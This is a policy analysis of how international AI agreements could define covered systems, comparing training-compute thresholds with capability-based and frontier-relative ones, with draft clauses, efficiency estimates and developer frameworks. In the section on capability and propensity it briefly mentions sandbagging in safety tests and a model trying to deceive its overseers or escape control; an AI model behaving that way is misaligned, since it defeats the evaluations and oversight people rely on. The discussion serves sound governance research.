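# Capability assessments as the basis for international AI thresholds

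## What compute thresholds do, why they were chosen and what they miss

Laws and draft treaties on advanced AI usually define which systems they cover by setting a threshold. A developer whose system exceeds it takes on certain duties or may not build the system at all. Since 2023, most legislators and treaty drafters have based the threshold on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Their underlying concern is dangerous capability, meaning an ability of an AI system that could cause severe harm if someone used it or nobody kept it in check, such as real help in making a biological weapon. Because this is hard to measure directly, they use training compute as an easily measured proxy.

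The main alternative to a compute threshold is one based on the dangerous capability itself, with tests to determine whether a system has it. Governments would then argue over test results instead of operation counts, and rival states may find those disputes harder to settle. How desirable the change is depends on how poorly compute thresholds now serve their purpose, and therefore on what that purpose is.

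A threshold in an agreement between states determines whom the agreement covers, so that a university laboratory or a small firm can easily tell that it falls outside. The agreement can require a developer that crosses the threshold to notify an authority, run safety tests or protect the model against theft. A stricter agreement can forbid training runs above the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any site with enough capacity to break an agreement must be under control, so the threshold also determines the smallest hidden site that inspectors must be able to find.

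A compute threshold that suits one of these uses may suit another badly. If a threshold that triggers testing is too low, some developers do unnecessary paperwork. If a threshold that forbids training is too low, the world loses useful systems, and if it is too high, the agreement permits the training it was meant to prevent.

### The unit and the figures

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb for a standard language model is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then multiply by six. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a six followed by 24 zeros. FLOP per second measures the speed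 of a chip or a cluster of chips, and some rules limit that as well.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with the Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which at its peak performs 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about a thousand A100s a year. Using an optimistic assumption about the cost of renting newer chips, Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of that size would cost $7 million and one of 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million, excluding staff and experiments.

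The best-known compute thresholds come from four legal instruments: the European Union's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants states to halt work on superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task), produced the most detailed draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains its text. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in three other proposals, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre.

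| Rule or draft | Training compute (FLOP) | What follows above the line | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk: notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Published safety policies, incident reports | In force in California; from January 2027 in New York |
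| MIRI draft | 10^22 | Prior approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | Ban | Proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Ban | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^25 | Licence | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | Ban | Proposal |

The European figure carries the most legal weight. Exceeding it creates only a presumption that a model meets a legal definition based on capability, and the provider may try to rebut that presumption. But the European Commission now has enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In the United States, the federal threshold lapsed with the order that set it, but the states kept the same figure.

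The draft treaties' thresholds for a ban differ by a factor of a thousand. MIRI's is the lowest, at 10^24 FLOP, and some existing models already exceed it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that a training run at the threshold would cost about a million dollars. People could keep using older models above the threshold and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. MIRI does not think a 10^24 FLOP model is dangerous in the sense that concerns it. But nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would need, so MIRI set the threshold well below the current frontier and describes it as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to produce it. MIRI says negotiators should revisit the number.

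### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest case for these figures while the American order was still in force. They argue from a chain of correlations. Experiments on scaling laws had shown that a model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text, falls predictably as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage, because people can misuse them for more purposes and more people come to rely on them. These correlations are all loose. Models get worse at some tasks for a while as they scale, some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and the risk from a given ability depends on who has access to it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute a very crude proxy for risk.

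They still recommend a compute threshold because it is practical for regulators. A developer can easily calculate training compute from the model's design and the amount of data. The result is a single number, whereas there are dozens of test scores, and they go out of date. Runs that use tens of thousands of chips are planned in advance, so the developer knows the figure before training starts, and a duty such as securing the model against theft can apply from the first day. A company that supplies computing power can in principle confirm the total without seeing the model's design. With training methods held fixed, a developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model, whereas one who deliberately fails a capability test may be able to keep the ability. And because compute costs money, the threshold doesn't affect small developers.

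They compare compute with capability tests on the same points and find the tests better only in how closely they track risk. They therefore propose using compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, then using evaluations to determine what safeguards the developer must adopt. MIRI, whose purpose is much more restrictive, has a simpler argument for compute. It would prefer to base the threshold directly on capability, but objects that a test comes after training, when it may be too late.

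The argument made sense when EU legislators drafted the Act. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, then made up 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to an analysis published jointly by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and Google DeepMind's AI Policy Perspectives newsletter. The scaling laws describe pretraining, so they covered nearly all of the compute that a threshold would count.

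### How the link to capability weakens

Better methods are the oldest reason that a fixed compute threshold becomes a less accurate guide to capability. Each year researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less computation by changing the model's design, the training procedure or the data. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start takes 10^26 / *r*^*t* after *t* years. The requirement drops below 10^25 FLOP once *r*^*t* exceeds 10, which takes 1/log₁₀ *r* years. This is 2.1 years if compute needs fall threefold each year, the figure commonly used until recently.

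That rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the pretraining compute needed for fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. Anson Ho has since estimated a much faster decline. In the Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), his best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year when training after the pretraining stage is included, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, the compute needed for a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would fall to the European threshold in one year, or in seven months to 3.3 years across the interval.

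Ho presents this as a personal judgement that might change from one day to the next, and the evidence for it is thin. One way to measure the rate is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with ever less compute, and draw a line through them. Often only a handful of models are available, and some of the resulting slopes are absurd. The other way is to fit a statistical model of compute, time and performance, which requires its own assumptions. One of these is that all laboratories have equally good methods at any moment, and Ho concedes that, because of it, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers estimated.

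Other estimates are both higher and lower. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits lines through record-setting models, using capability scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and estimates 60-fold progress a year under one weighting of capability levels. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6-fold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
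|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold, at fixed data and model size | 4.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | about 2.7-fold, pretraining only | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI (Ho, 2026) | 10-fold (2 to 50), all training | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |
| MIRI | about 60-fold, least compute of any model at a given level | 7 months |

Much of this disagreement is about what to count. Gundlach isolates the effect of new algorithms by holding data and model size constant. But someone who wants a dangerous ability for less than 10^25 FLOP will also use better data, someone else's training recipe and whatever else is available. The relevant quantity for a treaty is the least compute anyone would need to reach the ability by any route, and the higher estimates come closer to that. They are also noisier, and they depend on benchmark scores that developers can inflate by training for the benchmark.

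*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some innovations save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Ho reports that replacing an older type of network with a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, total savings exceed a factor of 20,000. If so, some of the progress credited to new discoveries came from the growth of training runs, and if a treaty stopped that growth, its compute threshold would also become outdated more slowly. But the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and Ho suspects that most recent gains come from better data. A treaty that capped compute would not stop gains of that kind.

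**Distillation** also breaks the link between training compute and capability. A small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", gaining much of what the teacher learned without repeating its training. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance and used 3% of the compute. Regulators typically count the student's training run but not the teacher's. A related practice is to train a model on text written by another model. Producing such text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining, an unusually high share. The EU counts compute spent on synthetic data towards the total, but the American order did not. Neither approach accounts for the strength of the model that wrote the text, which is the main source of the benefit.

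A teacher trained above the compute threshold is already subject to the agreement, but that is enough only while the teacher is under control. If its developer has released the weights or sells access to the model, anyone can train a student from it, and the student's developer may not have to report to anyone.

Since 2024, reinforcement learning after pretraining has done more than any other change to make training compute a less reliable guide to capability. In this stage the model attempts problems, receives a reward for good answers and learns to reason at length before it replies. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth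 of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that spending the same compute on more pretraining would hardly have raised the scores. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer in use, so the comparison overstates the contribution of training alone. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining.

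An operation in post-training adds more capability than one in pretraining, but a simple total of training compute counts them equally. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining, because later training usually made up around 1% of the total and the scaling laws did not cover it. The scaling laws still don't cover it, but its share may no longer be small. Epoch AI's figures show that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months in 2025 and could soon make up most of the total. MIRI's draft bans post-training above a separate, lower compute threshold, which roughly accounts for the greater effect of each operation.

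Capability also depends on what happens after training. A model can produce many answers and keep the best, reason for longer, or use tools such as a web browser and a programming environment. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) observes that the European, American and British regimes attach their duties to training, not to computation at the time of use. Citing earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to stay under a compute threshold, Ansari singles out added computation at the time of use because it needs no additional training. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that uses much more computation on each answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The extra computation is needed for every answer, but that would matter little to someone who needs only one good answer to a dangerous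 question.

Heim and Koessler foresaw part of this. They cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, and suggest that regulators set the threshold an order of magnitude lower to allow for them. But a fixed margin becomes outdated as these improvements continue. Multiplying it by the yearly efficiency gain would count some progress twice, since Ho's tenfold estimate already includes progress in later training. The threshold also needs to be set separately for specialised systems. Models built for particular biological tasks generally take about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose ones, and the quality of their data matters more. The American order therefore set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, though Heim and Koessler doubt whether even that made sense, because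 so little is known about scaling in biology.

### How many models a fixed figure will cover

Methods that need less compute allow capable models to stay below the threshold, but the number of models above it also rises as training budgets grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed it. They projected the world's supply of AI compute, with median growth of about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go into training models for release. They divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, then ran a thousand simulations to get a range of counts.

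Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81 (both ranges are 90% intervals). They expect each year to add more models than the year before. When they published in April 2025, the counts were about 30 and 2. When they tested their method on 2020 to 2023, the actual counts all fell within its 90% intervals, sometimes close to the edge.

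These are counts of models worldwide, and any one authority might have to supervise more or fewer. European law does not cover a model offered only in China, but it may cover a firm that substantially modifies another developer's model. The underlying database lists only notable models, so the medians are probably too low. The forecast also counts every model above the threshold, whether or not it is dangerous. If Ho is roughly right about efficiency, many of the 165 models will be ordinary commercial products by 2028, and some models it does not count will be able to do what only the largest could do in 2025.

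In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold within months, and that experts and national governments had urged the European Commission to update it.

### Replies from defenders of the figure

Heim and Koessler's main answer is that a compute threshold is only an initial filter. Regulators in other fields also use such filters. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users because size is a quick sign that a platform may matter, and closer examination follows. A filter can flag many harmless models without doing much harm, provided that the next stage clears them.

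Using compute as a first filter is harder to defend when it misses a dangerous model, because nobody examines the models it misses. How serious this is depends on which danger a regulator has in mind. Epoch AI expects new capabilities to keep appearing first in the models with the largest compute budgets. If that holds, a compute threshold will catch the first system that can, for example, guide a novice through making a pathogen. But a later system with the same ability, trained two years afterwards with, say, a hundredth of the compute, may fall below the threshold. The filter therefore works reasonably well for an agreement meant to give early warning of new abilities, but poorly for one meant to stop a known ability from spreading. The filter argument does not justify a ban above a compute threshold, because a filter relies on later tests to clear harmless models. The MIRI draft provides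 no such test above 10^24 FLOP, apart from exceptions that the parties might agree for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

Defenders also point out that compute thresholds can be revised. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold as technology develops, and the MIRI draft also allows its figures to change. But revision has been slow. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's plans. Two months later, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had still not committed to a change.

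People who want to revise the thresholds disagree on whether to raise or lower them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would spare regulators and developers a growing number of routine cases. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that efficiency gains require a lower threshold to guard against catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Heim and Koessler recognized both pressures but did not resolve the dilemma. They added that efficiency gains set only the maximum rate at which the threshold might need to fall, since society may meanwhile learn to defend itself against a given capability. Ho's central estimate puts that maximum at a factor of ten a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 at the start of 2026 would need to fall to 10^23 by the start of 2028 to cover the same capabilities. This would also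 increase the number of models that regulators and developers have to deal with. In 2023, Kumar and Manning's data included 4 models above 10^25 FLOP and 54 above 10^23.

The limits of detection also restrict how low a treaty that bans training runs can set its threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably identify a data centre of about 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip for AI, largely by the cooling plant that a 10-megawatt site needs. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a hospital's. MIRI's drafters calculate that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. By the same arithmetic, a site with 1,000 of them would reach 10^24 in twelve days and 10^25 in about four months. Satellites therefore could not reliably detect a site capable of breaking a 10^24 ban within a fortnight, and inspectors would have to rely on tracking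 chips from the factory, on informants and on intelligence services. MIRI's drafters admit that their limit of 16 unmonitored chips probably cannot be policed reliably. To slow the rate at which the threshold becomes outdated, their agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, which is far more intrusive than counting operations.

The remaining proposal is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for instance by covering every model within a factor of ten of it. Heim and Koessler mention this as a way to make the threshold update automatically. Kumar and Manning find that it would keep the workload steady, at a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, though the 90% intervals range from 6 to 35. A steady workload is an advantage for an authority with a fixed staff.

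Kumar and Manning acknowledge that a relative threshold makes sense only if a model's danger depends on how it compares with the frontier. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a relative threshold would rise with it. Meanwhile, the compute needed for any particular ability falls by perhaps a factor of ten each year. The gap between the threshold and the compute needed for that ability would then grow by a factor of fifty each year. A year after regulators had closely examined a model, developers would not have to report new models that were equally capable. If the parties to a treaty did halt the growth of training runs, the relative threshold would become fixed.

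## Defining regulated systems by dangerous capability

A capability threshold covers a system because of what it can do, however little compute was used to train it. It covers a small model that learned a dangerous skill from a larger one, as well as a model that acquired the same skill in a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The drawback is that negotiators have to define the skill precisely enough for two governments that distrust each other to classify systems the same way.

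### Capability, propensity, risk and incidents

An AI system has a dangerous capability if it could feasibly be used to cause, or could cause by itself, a specified severe harm that would be much harder to cause without it. This applies even if nobody has used the system that way and even if it ordinarily refuses such requests.

Propensity is what a system tends to do. A chatbot trained to refuse questions about weapons has a low propensity to help an attacker, but anyone who gets past the refusals can still use whatever information it has. Conversely, a weak model may try to deceive its overseers and fail. A threshold for human misuse can ignore propensity, because the attacker supplies the intention. Propensity matters more when the danger is that the system itself escapes control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, defines sandbagging (underperforming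 in a safety test compared with real use) as both an ability and a propensity.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its size, and both depend on the world outside the system. For one kind of misuse, the expected harm in a year is roughly *n* × *p* × *h*, where *n* is the number of attempts, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from a success. A capability threshold concerns how far the system raises *p*. If a model raises *p* from 1% to 5%, expected successes rise from 0.1 to 0.5 a year when there are ten attempts. When there are a thousand, they rise from 10 to 50, so the risk is a hundred times greater even though the model's capability is the same.

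Some researchers would prefer to regulate risk directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, give the example of a rule that a company must impose less than a 1% existential risk per month, which would permit about 11% over a year. They think such a threshold would be ideal if governments could administer it well, but they concede that the risk estimates are subjective. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, notes that aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail. Nobody has such records for advanced AI, and the Forum describes capability thresholds as a compromise, since they are more closely tied to risk than compute is and easier to measure than risk itself.

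An incident is limited evidence of a model's capability. If a model helped a criminal break into a bank's network, the incident shows that it could help someone that skilled at least once. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed, or whether the criminal would have succeeded without it. The absence of incidents is even weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability, since perhaps nobody has tried to use it.

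### From a phrase to a clause

A usable capability threshold has to specify the harmful task, the user the system helps, what that user could do without the system, the level of success that counts, and the testing conditions. The phrase "can help make biological weapons" specifies only part of the task and, read literally, covers a search engine.

"Making biological weapons" could mean anything from explaining how a disease spreads to carrying out an attack, and a system may help with only the early stages. Negotiators can narrow the phrase by agreeing on a list of biological agents and counting only systems that can help with the whole process, from acquiring an agent to releasing it. They also need harmless stand-in tasks of similar difficulty, since no test should produce a weapon, and could keep these tasks in a confidential annex. The definition could then read "a system that can help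 someone complete the tasks in Annex A".

"Someone" could be a student or an experienced virologist. A model that repeats standard laboratory advice may greatly extend what the student can do but add nothing for the virologist. Drafters who worry about terrorism have reason to choose the student, because many more people have that level of training. Drafters also need to specify the person's time, budget and number of helpers, or the parties will test different things.

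The assessment must then compare the AI system with existing tools, because the system has not made the world more dangerous if people could already do the task with textbooks and an internet search. The result depends heavily on the date chosen for the comparison. Suppose 5% of students succeed without AI, and three successive models raise the figure to 15%, 25% and 35%. Each model adds only ten percentage points to what its predecessor made possible, so a threshold of 15 points above "existing tools" would never apply, although success has become seven times as common. If the comparison is instead with the tools of a fixed year before the first of these models, the second model crosses the threshold. But with a fixed date, once a dangerous model is freely available, the agreement will go on restricting new models that add little to the danger.

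The definition also needs to specify what level of success counts as "help". One way to measure this is through what the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls a threat simulation, in which novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps with and without the model, and testers compare how many succeed. The threshold can then be a percentage. Finally, the definition needs to specify the testing conditions, such as whether testers switch off the model's refusals, which tools they connect and how hard they work to draw out its best performance.

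With invented numbers, the clause might read:

> This agreement covers an AI system if at least 20% of people with a basic scientific education and no specialist laboratory training can use it to complete the tasks in Annex A within three months, and if this share is at least 15 percentage points higher than among similar people who use only tools that were publicly available at the end of 2021. For this test, the system has its safeguards disabled and is given the tools, further training and computing time listed in Annex B.

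The clause requires *p*₁ ≥ 0.20 and *p*₁ − *p*₀ ≥ 0.15, where *p*₁ is the success rate with the system and *p*₀ is the rate without it. Other numbers might work as well, and whether to compare the rates by difference or by ratio is also debatable. A system that raised the success rate from 0.1% to 2% would meet neither condition, yet it would make successful attacks twenty times as common for the same number of attempts. A ratio test would cover this system, but testers would need thousands of participants to measure a baseline rate of one in a thousand.

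The clause still needs a rule for doubtful results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It took the same approach to hacking when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one model. A treaty with this rule would cover some harmless systems, but under the opposite rule a developer would benefit from weak tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), reports that Righetti assumes policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety.

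### Hard cases

The clause would miss a model trained only on biological sequences, because it covers only novices making agents on the list. A novice may have no idea what to do with such a model, while an expert might use it to design an agent more dangerous than any listed. The model also cannot hold a conversation and would fail most general tests, but this alone does not exempt it, since the clause does not require general ability. The parties would need a separate clause about experts and new agents. That clause would be harder to test, since few experts are available and nobody should make the agent to check that it works.

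A language model might fail the tasks alone but complete them once someone connects it to a design program or automated laboratory equipment. OpenAI's highest biological threshold covers this case, because a model can cross it by completing the whole engineering or production cycle without human intervention when connected to tools and equipment. Under the worked clause, the result depends on Annex B. If a better tool appears next year, a model that was below the threshold can cross it without changing. The parties would therefore have to update the annex and test old models again. If a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are already public, the second test may come too late to contain the model. The parties would also have to decide whether the duties fall on the model's developer, the tool's maker or whoever connected the two.

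Safeguards present a different problem, because a company may run a capable model behind filters that block nearly every dangerous request, and tests of the filtered product could then find no uplift. A thief who copied the weights would have the model without the filters, and could train away its refusals. The clause therefore specifies testing with safeguards disabled. The model is then above the threshold, but the agreement might let the company offer it to the public as long as the filters hold and the weights are secure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has this structure. It recommends that a developer whose model crosses the policy's novice threshold make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of the weights will make catastrophic harm by individuals and small teams significantly more likely.

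The last case is an ability that ordinary software already provides. Suppose 60% of novices can complete some harmful task with a program from 2020, and 70% can with a new AI model. The model passes the 20% test but adds only ten points, so the clause excludes it. Developers use a similar filter. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce the same outcome at the same scale, for the same cost and by the same kind of actor. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) likewise reserves its members' frameworks mainly for cases where a model is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. OpenAI's reference to cost is important because a clause with no limits on time, money or team size would treat software that lets a skilled team do something in a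 year the same as a model that lets one person do it in a weekend.

### The thresholds that developers use

Companies wrote most of the capability thresholds now in use. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, promised to publish safety frameworks. Under their pledge, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

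The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the commitments don't specify a harmful task, user, baseline or level of success. A company may define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. It should take advice from its home government "as appropriate", but the company decides. The commitments also apply only to general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced models, so they exclude the narrow biology model.

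OpenAI and Anthropic have since written similar thresholds for helping novices with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the framework containing it was still the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's is from the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026.

| Part of the threshold | OpenAI, "High" | Anthropic, "non-novel" weapons |
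|---|---|---|
| Task | Create known biological or chemical threats | Create or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| User | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree |
| Comparison | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 | None stated |
| Level of success | "Meaningful" assistance that enables the task | Ability to "significantly help" |
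| Conditions of testing | None in the threshold itself | None in the threshold itself |

The two companies have nearly the same user in mind. Anthropic's threshold includes deployment while OpenAI's stops at creation, so a model that helped a novice produce an agent but not release it might cross only OpenAI's. The biggest gap in both definitions is that they don't specify how much a model must raise the user's chance of success. "Meaningful" and "significantly" could mean a rise of two percentage points or of fifty, so two honest assessors with the same data could reach opposite findings. OpenAI acknowledges that its decision rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

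The companies differ more on help to experts. OpenAI's threshold is a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US government's most serious class. Anthropic's is a model that can replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, for weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Anthropic suggests, for example, a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023, while OpenAI's novice threshold uses 2021, so only Anthropic's baseline includes the first chatbots. If a model reached its threshold, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, whereas Anthropic plans to extend its existing level of protection to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on early detection.

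Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* offers a method for choosing the task. In the September 2025 version, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, and sets each "critical capability level" at the minimal set of abilities a model would need. Negotiators could use the same method if they agreed on the paths.

Specifying an amount of harm also does not determine how much help a model must give to cross a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet OpenAI uses almost exactly the same words for the novice threshold in both, so the lower figure for harm did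 not change how much help a model has to give.

The companies define their thresholds for AI research in more numerical terms. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace its whole research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. OpenAI's highest threshold includes a sustained fivefold acceleration, with an improvement that took about five months in 2024 taking four weeks. These definitions are more exact than "significant help", but an acceleration can be measured only once it is under way. OpenAI calls its measure a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier sign, a superhuman AI research agent.

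*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will do or to determine whether it has done what it promised. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median score.

Companies also rewrite their thresholds often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the April revision clarified the threshold for AI research, because readers could take the original to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity when the company meant a doubling of progress. The May revision reworded the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to match more closely the danger the company had in mind. Such corrections are to a company's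 credit, and they show how hard thresholds are to draft even for a single organisation. States would have to negotiate each correction with their adversaries.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Another approach is to cover the most capable systems, whether or not they have a specific dangerous capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of general benchmarks. It cites a similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum: a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The Seoul commitments also define the models they apply to in relative terms.

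These definitions rely on performance, so they don't become outdated when developers learn to train with less compute. They also don't require a theory of how a biological attack would unfold. But like a compute threshold set relative to the largest training run, they move with the frontier and can stop covering models that are still dangerous. Suppose that on some general scale of capability a particular danger begins at 100 points. The best model scores 110, and the frontier rises by 20 points a year. A rule that covers models less than a year behind the frontier applies to every model above 90, including a dangerous one at 105. A year later the best model scores 130, and the rule covers only models above 110. The model at 105 is no longer covered, although it is as capable as before and more people probably have access to it.

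The rule can also err in the opposite direction, by covering models before any of them is dangerous. When the best model scores 80 points, the rule covers every model above 60, although none is dangerous in this respect. If progress stopped for more than a year, perhaps because of a treaty, at most one model could satisfy the Forum's definition, since the rest would no longer outperform every established rival. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems within their definition.

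They chose it to decide which companies should undergo audits, and its errors are tolerable for that purpose because an auditor can learn a good deal from examining the leading systems even if none is dangerous. They also recognise that a specialised system might have dangerous abilities and still score poorly on general benchmarks, so they suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. A system that crossed any one of these would be covered.

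Lifland and colleagues propose a moving limit for another purpose, to slow the feedback from each generation of AI to the next. Companies could use AI to automate their own research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. This delay would slow the feedback regardless of what the models can do, but it would be useless as a limit on weapons knowledge, because a model would still contain the same knowledge nine months later.

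Naming a specific model as the reference keeps the threshold from drifting. In a proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review, the campaign group PauseAI would cover models expected to exceed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. But there was never much reason to think that danger began just above GPT-4, and many commercial models now surpass it.

### What experts support

In September and October 2024, researchers from Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD surveyed specialists about the different kinds of threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 166 of the 379 people invited. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives average ratings.

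| Kind of threshold | What defines it | Support for having it | A use that respondents favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | 0.28 | Choosing systems for further scrutiny (0.68) |
| Capability | Abilities, together with adequate safeguards | 1.13 | Showing when a system needs more safeguards (1.21) |
| Red line | Abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards | 1.01 | Withdrawing or shutting down a released system (1.07) |
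| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | 1.07 | Informing the decision to release (1.22) |

Respondents disagreed most about the statement that there should be compute thresholds. They largely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable (1.20). Respondents from private companies slightly opposed using compute as a filter (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79).

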